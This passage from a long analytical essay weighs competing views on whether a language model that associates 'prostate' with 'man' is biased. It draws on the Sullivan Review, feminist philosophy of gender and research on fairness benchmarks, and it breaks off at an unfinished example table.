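| 2000–2009 | 46 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| 2010–2014 | 35 | 31 | 2 | 0 | 68 |
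| 2015–2019 | 18 | 29 | 19 | 3 | 69 |
| 2020 onward | 12 | 11 | 29 | 18 | 70 |

The share of survey questions that were about sex and used the word "sex" fell from 84% in the 1990s to 17% from 2020 onward. The meaning of "gender" changed over the same period, so two surveys with the same label may have measured different things.

Sullivan objects in particular to hybrid questions, which most people answer with their sex and some answer with their identity. In an invented example, a survey reaches 5,000 people of each sex, including 25 trans people in each group. If the trans respondents give their identity and everyone else gives their sex, the answers match sex for 9,950 of the 10,000 people, and the correlation with sex is 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. An analyst who uses both sex and the hybrid answers to explain earnings will struggle to separate their effects, because they differ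 for only 50 people. Answers to a separate yes-or-no question about being trans would have no correlation with sex in this example, and they would identify the trans respondents.

Sullivan therefore recommends asking everyone for their sex, with "female" and "male" as the answers, and asking about trans identity separately. Her most urgent examples come from medicine. She warns that doctors can lose information they need for care and screening when the National Health Service gives a patient a new number and changes the "gender" marker.

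A defender of the baseline view can extend this reasoning to language models. A team that treats a score as a target will change the model to improve that score. If the score penalises a link between "prostate" and "male", the team will weaken a link that a medical system needs. For example, after debiasing, the 2016 word embedding offered "colon" as the feminine counterpart of "prostate". This single result from an old kind of model shows that such damage is possible, but not that it is common.

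The best objection to this baseline comes from Sullivan's own principle. If sex and gender identity are separate variables, a model should keep them separate too, associating "prostate" with "male" but not necessarily with "he". Sullivan recommends that organisations record how a person wants to be addressed separately from their sex. For example, a trans man's record might give his sex as female and his title as "Mr". A model that follows the folk mapping may infer from "Mr" that he has no cervix and leave him out of cervical screening, losing the information about sex that Sullivan wants to preserve.

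A defender can reply that Sullivan ties the words to sex again when she discusses reporting. She writes that "women" and "men" are synonymous with adult human females and males, and that analysts should be free to use them. She adds that sensitivities about how to refer to a particular person should not apply to statements about groups. On this approach, a model could write "women have a higher risk of this disease" and still call the trans man "he". The test sentence about "the person who has a prostate" is about one person but nobody in particular, so it falls between the two cases, and Sullivan's recommendations don't determine how a model should complete it. Her argument about lost data would also be just as strong if analysts wrote "females" instead of "women".

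### Responses to the Sullivan Review

The Government Statistical Service, which sets common standards for British official statistics, found similar inconsistencies when it reviewed 101 active UK surveys for *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026). Seventy-one questions on sex offered only "female" and "male", six used other pairs such as "men" and "women", and thirteen added options such as "intersex" or "non-binary". The Service warns that such differences make data harder to compare. This supports Sullivan's diagnosis, but any of several definitions could make surveys consistent.

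Jay Todd and Felicity Callard published the first peer-reviewed academic response to the Sullivan Review in February 2026. According to the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026), they argue that Sullivan misrepresents the science of sex development and that her approach would make research worse. They say that some intersex people could not accurately answer a question with only two options, and that a broader account of sex could reduce the risk of clinical harm. They also object to interviewers recording a person's sex by observation, because this could misclassify both cisgender and trans people.

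Sullivan holds that intersex people have a sex and are not a third category. Using what she calls conventional definitions, she puts them at 0.018% of births, though she acknowledges that there is no single agreed definition. Small numbers create a practical problem for surveys, as the Government Statistical Service also notes. In a survey of 100,000 people, about 18 would be intersex by her figure, but if 0.5% of the others ticked the intersex box by mistake, they would add about 500 false cases. This is a good reason to leave the box off a general survey, but not to leave intersex people out of a benchmark, because a designer can write test sentences about them without relying on anyone to tick a box.

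Each side predicts that the other's approach will damage research. Times Higher Education's *City v-c backs Sullivan Review on gender question in research* (2026) quotes Anthony Finkelstein, the head of City St George's, University of London, who expects research that omits sex to be "weaker and less reliable". In its *Statement on the Sullivan Review*, the campaign group TransActual expects Sullivan's measures to make data on sex and gender far less reliable. Running the same study with both sets of questions would give better evidence than either prediction. For language models, the equivalent would be training one model towards each baseline and comparing their errors on medical records that include trans and intersex patients.

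### Whether a neutral test can call ordinary usage biased

People with no settled view about what "woman" means can accept the neutrality argument. Many English speakers use the word for people they take to be female. A metric that scores this usage as bias relies on a theory of gender that many of those speakers reject. Readers who see only the score may take it for a technical finding, and engineers may retrain a model because of it. On this argument, researchers can defend the theory but should not build it into a metric.

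Sullivan comes closest to making this case, although she writes about public bodies. She cites the code of practice for official statistics, which requires their producers to be impartial, and warns against activism among civil servants. She also advises organisations to test general questions on the whole population and not to assume that campaign groups are experts in question design. A designer of bias tests could follow this advice by asking a broad sample of people to judge the answer key.

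Critics reply that the usual link between sex and gender is also a contested theory. Times Higher Education's *Trans research 'at risk' if data collection guidance adopted* (2026) reports Todd and Callard's complaint that Sullivan presents her definition as unquestionable science and as the ordinary mainstream view. They also think choosing Sullivan allied the review with gender-critical feminism, which prioritizes sex over gender identity. Sullivan declined to comment. If impartiality rules out a metric built on an identity-based definition, it seems to rule out one built on "adult human female" too.

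Dembroff's deeper objection is that gender words are often not neutral descriptions. Two people can agree about someone's body, social role and identity and still disagree about whether to call that person a woman. Dembroff infers that in such disputes people use the word mainly to express a view about how others should treat the person. If Dembroff is right, anyone who writes an answer key that accepts only "a man" for the prostate sentence is also taking a position on how to treat people.

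Byrne answers with a case from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He and his doctor can agree about every ache and still disagree about whether it is arthritis, and the man is wrong because arthritis affects joints. So when people agree on the underlying facts but still disagree about whether a word applies, that doesn't prove the word is prescriptive. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the patient would normally accept the doctor's authority over "arthritis", whereas the two sides in the dispute over "woman" recognise no common authority. Byrne himself advises keeping politically charged contexts out of the inquiry, which is hard to do when testing how models describe trans people's bodies.

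The neutrality argument is strongest against the label "bias". A researcher could publish the log-probability ratio for "a man" and "a woman" after the prostate sentence and leave readers to judge it. But a designer who showed the same restraint couldn't label the usual answer "factual", as Veloso and Schütze did with first names. Folk-consistent answers would then be neither penalised nor rewarded, and the baseline view needs them to be rewarded. Its defenders can say that every test must start from some usage and that established usage is the obvious choice, so anyone who wants a different standard must argue for it. That is a reasonable rule for debate, but it doesn't show that a model treats people fairly when it follows established usage.

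### A default with exceptions

Many people who defend ordinary usage don't apply it rigidly. They expect someone with a prostate to be a man, but they will sincerely call a trans colleague "she". Strictly speaking, they don't hold the folk mapping, which allows no exceptions. A defender can answer that hardly anyone believes the strict version and that the baseline view only needs a mapping that is correct enough.

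Someone who argues from neutrality or data quality can give this answer, but it fits badly with the argument from meaning. On Byrne's definition, a trans man with a uterus is a woman whom other people call a man, so he is not an exception to the rule that adults with a uterus are women. Anyone who counts him as a man has given up that definition, at least for that use of the word, and needs another reason to keep the default.

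Allowing exceptions also gives metrics based on log-probability ratios the finite target they need. Under the strict mapping, "a woman" has a probability of zero after the prostate sentence, so the ratio is infinite, which no working language model can match. Suppose a defender chooses shares of 99% and 1%, leaving aside how common the exceptions really are. The target ratio is then log 99, or about 4.6. By that standard, a model with shares of 99.99% and 0.01% follows the usual link too closely. Its shares differ from the target shares by only about one percentage point, but its ratio is about 9.2, twice the target.

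## The case for counting the usual link between sex and gender as a bias

Even a default that allows exceptions makes "a man" far more likely than "a woman" after the prostate sentence. Supporters of the bias view object to the default itself. They argue that a tight link between bodies and gender words makes some people seem abnormal or impossible, and that a model trained on human writing learns the link and repeats it to its users. Hafner and colleagues take this argument from the philosopher Judith Butler, who holds that people create gender by acting and speaking in gendered ways. Instead of relying on Butler, supporters could follow the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who proposes deciding what gender words are for and then defining them to serve that purpose.

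### Butler's theory of performativity

*Gender Trouble* (Butler, 2011), first published in 1990, argues that people create the impression of a stable inner gender by repeating acts that their society recognises as masculine or feminine. This reverses the common view that clothes, gestures and speech express a gender already inside the person. *Subjects of Sex/Gender/Desire* (Butler, 1998), an abridgement of the book's first chapter, states the claim most bluntly: "There is no gender identity behind the expressions of gender."

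"Performative" here means bringing something about by saying or doing it, not pretending. Someone who says "I now pronounce you married" at a wedding makes the couple married. Devinney and colleagues use this example and add a smaller one, in which people who introduce themselves with a name and pronouns help to shape how others perceive their gender. In Butler's view, people don't choose a gender freely, because society presses them into one and no ungendered self exists beforehand to choose it.

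Feminists had distinguished biological sex from cultural gender to resist the idea that biology is destiny. Butler replies that if gender is the meaning a culture gives to a sexed body, nothing guarantees that "man" will apply only to male bodies, or that there will be only two genders. Butler then asks what sex itself consists of (anatomy, chromosomes or hormones) and who established it as a fact. If the fixed character of sex is open to dispute, sex may be "as culturally constructed as gender", and the distinction may collapse. On a milder reading, the physical differences between bodies are real and varied, but people sort bodies into two sexes through social practice.

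Language matters because it sets the limits of what Butler calls "the imaginable domain of gender". A culture that expects gender to follow from sex sees anyone who breaks the pattern as a developmental failure or a contradiction in terms. The 1999 preface to *Gender Trouble* gives the example of Butler's uncle, who because of his "anatomically anomalous body" spent the rest of his life in a Kansas institution, without family or friends.

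If repetition sustains the meanings of "man" and "woman", researchers can study those meanings through how writers use the words, as *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) does with fiction. A language model adds to the repetition, because it learns from existing text and then produces more. Hafner and colleagues conclude that models might actively reinforce the folk understanding of gender. Their conclusion is tentative because they measured what models predict and did not test whether readers' ideas change.

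*A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) tested a related part of the theory on systems that have no body. Each of 1,060 US adults had five short conversations with a language model, knowing that it was an AI. The researchers prompted the models to act at one of seven levels, from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6), and participants rated them on the same scale. Average ratings followed the prompted levels. The average for "neither masculine nor feminine" was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. One participant rated a model prompted to be "very feminine" as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded them of a husband or brother.

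The experiment shows that readers find gender in words alone. It doesn't show that gender is only performance, because participants had to give a rating, and sounding masculine is different from being a man. Byrne's example of Norah Vincent, who lived disguised as a man, relies on a similar distinction.

### Three demands on a model

Hafner and colleagues turn Butler's theory into three demands:

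1. A model should keep gender apart from sex, so that it doesn't treat being a man or a woman as a matter of biology.
2. It should represent all gender identity terms meaningfully, including "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit".
3. It should attach no harmful stereotypes to any of these terms.

The demand to separate gender from sex reflects Butler's argument that no gender follows from a body. The demand for meaningful terms applies the idea of an imaginable domain. If a model assigns "nonbinary" a lower probability than "windscreen" as a description of a person, it in effect leaves nonbinary people outside that domain.

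Hafner and colleagues focus on stereotypes about mental illness because doctors have long treated unusual sex or gender as a disorder. They cite the case of Herculine Barbin, a French intersex person born in 1838, whose "true" sex was the subject of medical examinations and legal debates. In the twentieth century, the main diagnostic manuals classified gender variance as a disorder. The American manual replaced "gender identity disorder" with "gender dysphoria" only in 2013, and some scholars argue that doctors still act as gatekeepers.

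A defender of the baseline view could agree that a model should recognise "nonbinary" as a word for people and should not link trans people with mental illness, yet still expect "a man" after the prostate sentence. Only the demand to keep gender apart from sex conflicts with using the folk mapping as a baseline, so evidence that models fail to meet the other two demands is not evidence against that baseline.

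The demand for meaningful terms also needs a standard. Hafner and colleagues call it erasure when a model gives "nonbinary" a very low probability. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure as giving something less emphasis than it would receive in a better alternative. Anyone who claims erasure has occurred must say what information the output should reflect, what a better output would look like, and which unjust patterns it would avoid repeating. For example, a meeting summary that omits one employee's contribution may erase that employee, but only if a good summary would have mentioned everyone.

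A designer might expect completions of the prostate sentence to reflect population statistics, ordinary English, or the full range of people who could have a prostate. A low probability for "nonbinary" may be accurate if the aim is to match population statistics, and looks most like erasure if the aim is to include everyone who could have a prostate. Liu and colleagues accept that the judgement is normative. The comparison with "windscreen" is attractive as a minimum standard. It avoids most of this dispute because people know that a person with a prostate is not a windscreen, whatever they think about gender.

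*Gender Trouble in Word Embeddings*, an earlier audit of BERT, also required, following Butler's theory, that a model adapt as social norms change. A single BERT model could not do this, although further training on new text might help. Metrics have the same problem, because an answer key based on today's usage will also go out of date.

### The claimed harms

Supporters of the bias view describe harms to several groups, including many women who are not trans. The table's examples come from Hafner and colleagues' audit, Devinney and colleagues, the press release *AI’s limited understanding of gender puts health equity at risk* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) and the article *Do language models have an issue with gender?* (Hafner, 2025).

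| People affected | Assumption | Claimed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trans women | A woman has a uterus and can conceive | Irrelevant or dangerous medical advice; exclusion from womanhood |
| Trans men | A person who gives birth is a woman | Misgendering; treating "he gave birth" as nonsense |
| Nonbinary people | Everyone is a man or a woman | Erasure; misgendering; automatic rejection of applications for jobs or public services |
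| Trans and nonbinary people | Unusual gender suggests mental illness | Physical illness mistaken for mental illness, with delayed treatment |
| Intersex people | Every body is simply male or female | Wrong conclusions from a single trait, such as high testosterone |
| Women who cannot or do not wish to conceive | Womanhood depends on the ability to conceive | A definition of womanhood that leaves them out |
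| Women after menopause or a hysterectomy | A woman has a typical reproductive profile | Misunderstood health needs |
| Women with polycystic ovary syndrome | High testosterone indicates a man | Wrong conclusions about who they are |

Devinney and colleagues also argue, more generally, that the folk model objectifies women who are not trans because it defines them by their bodies.

Most entries in the table are predictions about what could happen when people use a model. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the risks in healthcare are still poorly understood. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) offers more direct evidence from interviews in which trans and nonbinary participants discussed ChatGPT's answers. They called its treatment of nonbinary people condescending and stereotypical, and one objected that it reduced a nonbinary person to a struggle over gender. Some liked its neutral answers,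 while others thought that neutrality ignored gender diversity. These complaints support the demand about stereotypes, but they concern how ChatGPT portrays people, not whether it links organs with gender words.

The examples also involve two different inferences. Inferring "woman" from "uterus" may misgender a trans man, while inferring "uterus" from "woman" may lead to bad advice for a trans woman or a woman who has had a hysterectomy. Suppose that everyone with a uterus in a population is a woman, but 10% of the women have had a hysterectomy. Inferring "woman" from "uterus" would then always be right, but inferring "uterus" from "woman" would be wrong 10% of the time.

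The audit's sentences about sex put the bodily trait before the gender word, as the prostate sentence does, so they bear directly on the trans man's case but only indirectly on the others. To test the harm to women who have had a hysterectomy, a researcher would need sentences that begin with "the woman" and then refer to her body.

The testosterone example does go in the same direction as the audit, and it should trouble both sides. A woman with polycystic ovary syndrome is an adult human female, so Byrne's definition doesn't support inferring from her testosterone that she is a man, as a model might. Hafner's objection therefore doesn't require Butler's theory or any identity-based definition of "woman".

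### Defining "woman" for a purpose

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, separates three ways to answer "What is gender?" One is to describe the concept people already have. Another is to investigate, as a scientist might, what their words refer to in the world. Haslanger chooses a third, now usually called ameliorative inquiry, which is to work out what people need the concept for and which concept would best serve that purpose. She argues that a search for truth cannot settle the choice on its own, because there are too many truths and a theory has to select the ones that matter to its question.

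Haslanger's purpose is to fight injustice between the sexes. On the definition she proposes, someone is a woman if three conditions hold:

- Other people regularly see or imagine her as having bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
- The dominant ideology of her society marks people with those features as suited to a subordinate position.
- These facts play a part in her actually being subordinate in some respect, such as money, law or politics.

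The definition of "man" has the same structure, with male features in place of female ones and privilege in place of subordination. Haslanger accepts the surprising consequences that a female whom nobody subordinates for being female is not a woman in this sense, and that feminists should hope for a day when there are no women, though there would still be females. She doesn't claim that this is the only acceptable definition of "woman".

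On this account, a uterus is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a woman, because what matters is how others perceive and treat a person. But how others perceive a person's body is still essential to the definition, so a model that links "uterus" with "woman" may be describing the social system that Haslanger criticises, and her definition alone doesn't make that link an error. Her method is more useful to supporters of the bias view, because it lets them reject a concept for serving justice badly.

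Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and Inclusion*, objects that Haslanger's definition leaves out many trans women, and tests it on four situations. In the first, a trans woman keeps her identity private and others see her as a man. In the second, she presents as a woman but others think she is pretending. In the third, others respect her as a woman because they believe she has female bodily features. In the fourth, often found in trans communities, others respect her identity whatever they believe about her body. Under Haslanger's definition, she can count as a woman only in the third situation, and only if she is in it most of the time and faces subordination because of the features others perceive.

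Haslanger could answer that describing an oppressive system is not endorsing it, and that the system is wrong partly because it refuses to class all trans women as women. Jenkins grants that this would help if Haslanger gave other senses of "woman" equal weight. But Haslanger treats social class as the central sense and identity as secondary, so many trans women would be women only in a secondary sense. Changing the basis of subordination from perceived body to perceived identity would still leave out trans women who keep their identity private, because nobody perceives it.

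Jenkins therefore proposes two concepts of equal importance. Gender as class concerns how a society positions people because of their actual or imagined bodies, and gender as identity concerns how individuals take up gendered positions. Kirk-Giannini argues that accounts based on identity also leave out people they should include, and proposes that a person's gender depends on their gender identity if they have one, and otherwise on their social position.

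These proposals don't give a single answer for the prostate sentence. A society may well class the person as a man, while the person's identity remains unknown. A test designer who follows Jenkins would have to say which concept the test uses, and could fault a model for ruling out "a woman" only if the test concerns identity. Jenkins also starts from the premise that trans women are women, which supporters of Byrne reject and Jenkins doesn't defend in the article.

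Haslanger's method is also difficult to use in a metric. She writes that her priority is to suggest how people might usefully revise what they mean, rather than to capture what they already mean. A language model learns from people who mostly haven't adopted the revision, so a low score may show only that the model learned their usage. The metric's designer has to argue separately that the model should have learned something else.

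### Does the metric presuppose two sexes?

Hafner and colleagues' audit uses five male sex characteristics ("male", "penis", "prostate", "testosterone" and "XY chromosomes") and five female ones ("female", "vagina", "uterus", "estrogen" and "XX chromosomes"). One of its scores pairs each item with a counterpart from the other list, such as "prostate" with "uterus". Sorting traits this way takes the division into two sexes as given, whereas Butler suggests that society constructs it. Devinney and colleagues' objection to the cancer analogy, that the organs are not equivalent, also applies to the pairing. No test sentence combines traits from both lists, so the audit provides little evidence about intersex people who have such a combination.

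In their appendix, Hafner and colleagues label characteristics male or female "according to the folk understanding". Researchers who want to measure how closely a model follows an assumption have to write that assumption down, just as a survey of belief in astrology has to name the star signs. If the labels serve this purpose, a high score shows that a model follows the folk mapping, whether or not that mapping is correct.

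That defends the measurement but not the demand to keep gender apart from sex. According to Kakoliris, Butler thinks the distinction between sex and gender helps keep gender binary, because it protects the idea of a natural sex that exists before anyone talks about it. Butler wants to show that the distinction doesn't exist, but Hafner and colleagues rely on it when they criticise models for conflating the two.

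One could make this case without claiming that society constructs sex. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), which concerns software that guesses people's gender, treats sex as largely biological and gender as social and psychological. It criticises the same conflation without following Butler, and it allows that biological sex may be a spectrum. On this basis, the two lists are a simplification rather than a contradiction. But the argument then depends on "man" and "woman" being words for gender in this sense, which Byrne denies.

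Devinney and colleagues grant that performativity is not the only possible theory of gender, but recommend it as a fruitful one for research on bias. Its fruitfulness is a good reason to ask questions that other tests miss, such as how a language model treats "genderqueer", but it doesn't give someone with a different theory a reason to accept that an answer that fits the folk view of gender is wrong.

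Butler also declines to prescribe how people should live gender, but an audit needs a rule for what counts as a good result. Hafner and colleagues go further and suggest that researchers could use the variety of a model's outputs to help shape social norms. Butler's 1999 preface gives them some support, because Butler writes that nobody can oppose existing norms without some view of how the gendered world ought to be. But that view then becomes part of the metric, and people who don't share it can reasonably ask for it to be stated.

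### From harm to error

Devinney and colleagues call the folk model both inaccurate and harmful, and these charges need different evidence. To support the charge of inaccuracy, they say that intersex people show that sex is not binary, that trans and nonbinary people show that gender is neither fixed nor binary, and that people don't actually judge one another's gender by physiology. These points count against the strict folk mapping if one accepts how Devinney and colleagues describe the people concerned. Byrne disputes their description of trans people, but he could accept the point about everyday judgement, since people may recognise a woman by her clothes or voice without thinking that these make her a woman.

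Harm is stronger evidence that a practice is unjust than that a concept is false. Suppose employers refused to hire people with blood type B. This would be unjust, but type B would still exist, and a test that detected it would still be accurate. If "woman" is like a blood type, the harms in the table are reasons to treat people better and to draw inferences more carefully, not to change the concept.

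Haslanger's method suits concepts that people decide how to define, such as legal adulthood. If legislators set the age of adulthood at 21 and this keeps capable 18-year-olds from voting, the harm is a good reason to lower it, and nobody has to prove that 21 was false. If "woman" is more like a legal category than a blood type, the harm a definition does bears directly on whether to use it. Butler would have a more fundamental objection to the comparison with blood types. On Butler's account, any decision about what counts as gender already involves norms, so there is no neutral description to start from.

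Anyone who chooses a concept by its effects must also count the harms of the alternative, including the lost medical information that worries Sullivan. Jenkins points out that groups with different aims can use the same method and arrive at different concepts. A feminist organisation that wants to include trans women has a reason to score the folk mapping as a bias, while a team that studies how diseases differ between the sexes may have a reason to keep a definition based on sex. Haslanger's method doesn't show that either group is mistaken.

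## The case for choosing the baseline by purpose

On the purpose-relative view, the feminist organisation and the disease researchers can both be right, because they need different tests. Supporters of this view judge a baseline by how well it fits the metric's stated purpose, and can still call it wrong if it doesn't fit.

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to choose which patients to remind about prostate screening and to write the letters. One patient is a trans woman who has a prostate and has asked the clinic to call her "Ms". The model will leave her off the list if it infers from "Ms" that she has no prostate, and will address her wrongly if it infers her title from her prostate.

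Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a way to work out what each job requires. They ask what benefit or harm is at stake, which factors justify treating people differently (the morally decisive ones), and which factors don't (the morally arbitrary ones). A system is fair in their sense if

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here b is the benefit or harm, d is the set of decisive factors, s and s′ are any two sets of arbitrary factors, and F gives the chance of each level of b. People with the same decisive factors should therefore have the same prospects, whatever their arbitrary factors. For the reminders, having a prostate is decisive and the patient's title is arbitrary. If 90% of the men with a prostate get a reminder but only 40% of the trans women with one do, the system is unfair. For the letters, the title the patient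 asked for is decisive and having a prostate is arbitrary.

Someone who thinks that trans women are men can accept the standard for the reminders and still dispute the one for the letters. Truong and colleagues think evaluators now choose such standards ad hoc. They want evaluators to state their choices so that others can argue about them, and don't claim to settle the disagreements themselves.

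### Disputes about metrics and disputes about concepts

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a reason to expect no agreement on a single baseline. He argued that some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, are essentially contested, meaning that people who use them properly will go on disputing their proper use. Each names something people value and has several parts that people weigh differently. One person may think a country democratic because its citizens can vote out the government, while another looks at how equal the citizens are. Gallie thought such people share a concept, rather than using one word for two things, because they look back to the same admired examples. He also thought they could argue rationally without ever reaching a verdict that binds everyone.

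Jacobs and Wallach apply the idea to fairness in computing. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

An invented example shows how both statements can be true. Two groups have 100 people each. In the first, 50 people reoffend, and in the second, 20 do. The program rates 50 people in the first group as high risk, and 40 of them reoffend. It rates 20 people in the second group as high risk, and 16 of them reoffend. A high-risk rating is right 80% of the time in both groups, as Northpointe's standard requires. But the program wrongly rates as high risk 10 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the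 80 in the second (5%). When groups reoffend at different rates, no program that makes mistakes can meet both standards.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that this disagreement about formulas is really about whether fairness requires a rating to mean the same thing for everyone or requires errors to affect each group equally often. They add that arguing about values in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

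The disagreement over the prostate sentence has the same form. Researchers who prefer an even split to the folk mapping want the answer to a different question, not a better formula for the same quantity. Some disputes are about formulas, though. Two researchers who both want a default with exceptions could still disagree about whether to measure a model's distance from that default in percentage points or as a log-probability ratio.

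Some traditions in the social sciences require agreement on what a concept means before anyone measures it. Jacobs and Wallach think it is more practical to let researchers proceed if they state which meaning they are using. American professional bodies for educational and psychological testing take a related position in their 2014 standards, which apply validity to an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, not to the test itself.

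Gender is less clearly an essentially contested concept than fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach say that it is one because understandings of it vary across cultures and over time, but Gallie's account requires more than variation. The concepts he describes express approval, and calling someone a woman doesn't usually praise her. A follower of Byrne could add that "woman" is an ordinary descriptive word that some people are mistaken about. The purpose-relative view can still hold, because "bias" fits Gallie's account well even if "woman" doesn't. Calling an association biased is a criticism, and people who agree on how to define "woman" may still disagree about which associations deserve criticism.

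Cao and Daumé write that, because gender is contested, some of their results may hold only under some frameworks. Their experiments suggest how to tell which. They tested five programs that work out what pronouns refer to on 95 documents, including Wikipedia articles about nonbinary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. The programs detected at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she" and about 90% of the uses of "they", but only about 13% of newer pronouns such as "ze". Readers can agree that a program missed a pronoun whatever their theory of gender. But the documents also have labels marking some pronouns as incorrect because they misgender the person, and a reader who thinks that "he" should follow sex would reject some of those labels.

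### Words and variables that depend on context

The view gets further support from philosophers who think that the meaning of "woman" varies with context, as the meaning of "tall" does. A tall jockey may be a short basketball player, and neither use of "tall" has to be the real one. Jennifer Saul explored a theory of this kind in 2012, under which someone counts as a woman in a given context if they are human and relevantly similar, by the standards of that context, to most people who have all the biological markers of female sex. The relevant similarity might be having a cervix when a doctor is deciding whom to screen for cervical cancer, and how someone lives when friends are deciding whom to invite to a women's reading group.

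Saul saw a serious difficulty with letting the speaker's standards decide who counts as a woman. A trans woman would then be saying something true when she says she is a woman, but so would someone who uses chromosomes as the standard and denies it. Her claim would be true only in a sense that her opponent could accept without changing their own view.

Esa Díaz-León replied in 2016 that the standards depend on the practical and moral considerations that bear on the person under discussion, not on the speaker's opinions. If chromosomes have no bearing on which facilities someone may use, a speaker who insists on them in answering that question is mistaken. The reply depends on moral claims that opponents will dispute, but it does allow speakers to be wrong about which standards apply.

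Each theory implies a different version of the purpose-relative view. On Saul's theory, a benchmark designer fixes the right answer by announcing a standard. Díaz-León's theory allows critics to object that the purpose doesn't justify the standard the designer announced. On either theory, the prostate sentence has no correct completion as it stands, because it leaves out the purpose of the question.

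Sarah Richardson makes a similar proposal about sex itself in *Sex Contextualism* (2022). She argues that biomedical researchers should choose the variable their study needs, without assuming that "sex" refers to the same underlying thing in every experiment. Cells in a dish may have XX or XY chromosomes, but they have no ovaries or testes. A researcher studying drug doses may need to know hormone levels or body weight more than chromosomes or reproductive organs. By the same reasoning, the questions in a test of a medical model should be about the organ or hormone that matters to the treatment.

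Sullivan's work on British surveys shows that if each study uses its own definition of sex, researchers can't easily combine the results or follow a trend over decades. A supporter of the purpose-relative view can treat comparison as another purpose and accept a single fixed definition for studies that serve it. Survey designers usually can't measure the relevant trait directly, as scientists often can in the laboratory research that Richardson mainly wrote about.

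### Descriptive, normative and correlation tests

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) divide fairness tests by the kind of standard they apply. Descriptive tests use factual questions, such as which religious group in Mexico has the better case for asylum in the United States. Normative tests call for a value judgement, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Correlation tests measure a model's associations, for example by comparing its completions of "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". They don't specify whether a good answer would reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

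The researchers reviewed 37 benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by treating every group alike. The table has 40 entries because some benchmarks have several parts.

| What the benchmark rewards | Descriptive | Normative | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating groups alike | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| Recognising a difference between groups | 0 | 3 | 4 |
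| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unclear case is a benchmark on how models respond when people disclose their gender. The review left out tests of pronoun resolution, which are common in research on gender, so the proportions may not hold for that field. More than half the entries are correlation tests, whose makers had not said what they wanted the model to match.

Wang and colleagues think that treating groups alike is often the wrong goal. They built eight benchmarks, four descriptive and four normative. Each has 1,000 questions whose correct answer singles out one group and 1,000 whose correct answer treats both groups the same. Two scores summarise the results:

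DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

On questions that call for a distinction, A counts the times the model picks the right group, B the times it picks the wrong one, and C the times it answers that there is no difference. On questions that call for equal treatment, D and E count the times it singles out one group or the other. DiffAware is therefore the share of the first kind of question that the model gets right, while CtxtAware falls when the model also singles out a group on the second kind. A model that always singled out a group, and chose the right one whenever there was one, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware. Guessing gives about a third on both.

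The researchers tested ten models in late 2024, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT and Claude families. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o looked almost perfectly fair on two established benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but seldom reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. Telling a model to avoid bias nearly always lowered DiffAware. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to look for differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

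Some later models have similar trouble. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the four normative benchmarks, including older models such as Gemma-2 9B and newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. Making each model decide whether a question called for a distinction before answering it gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. But these decisions were often wrong. Half the questions in each benchmark call for a distinction, yet GPT-5.6 Luna classified 97% of the affirmative action questions and 11% of the cultural appropriation questions that way. On two of the four benchmarks, supplying the correct decision barely improved the final answers.

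The eight benchmarks don't cover anatomy or other medical reasons for treating groups differently, and Wang and colleagues don't report gender separately from race or religion. Both sides of the prostate dispute can also cite the general lesson in their favour. Supporters of the baseline view will say a model should recognise that men and women differ in whether they have prostates, and supporters of the bias view will say it should also recognise that trans women differ from other women in this respect.

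Wang and colleagues would class "The person who has a prostate is ..." as a correlation test. They consider such tests useful for finding what to investigate, but too vague to show whether a model distinguishes groups correctly. A designer could turn the sentence into a descriptive question by asking what share of people with a prostate called themselves women in a particular survey. A normative version could ask how a clinic should address a patient who has a prostate and whose record gives the title "Ms", but the designer would also have to state the value behind the answer key.

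The line between descriptive and normative questions is less firm here than for asylum law. Wang and colleagues cite the American military draft as a plain case of legal difference because it applies to men and not to women. But the draft agency goes by sex at birth, so a trans woman must register and a trans man need not. Whether their statement is exactly true therefore depends on the disputed meaning of "men". Everyone could accept the answer to a question about "people recorded as male at birth".

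### One set of probabilities, three baselines

Once a researcher has chosen a baseline, the scoring is simple. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, define social bias as the distance between a model's associations and a set of reference associations. The reference might be the current state of society, the model's training text, or an ideal such as equal shares. The researcher measures how strongly the model associates a concept with each group, divides each figure by the total so that they sum to 1, and adds up the absolute differences from the reference. A score of 0 means the model matches the reference exactly.

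Suppose that three models complete the prostate sentence with the following shares (all the figures in this example are invented).

| Model | "a man" | "a woman" | "nonbinary" |
|---|---|---|---|
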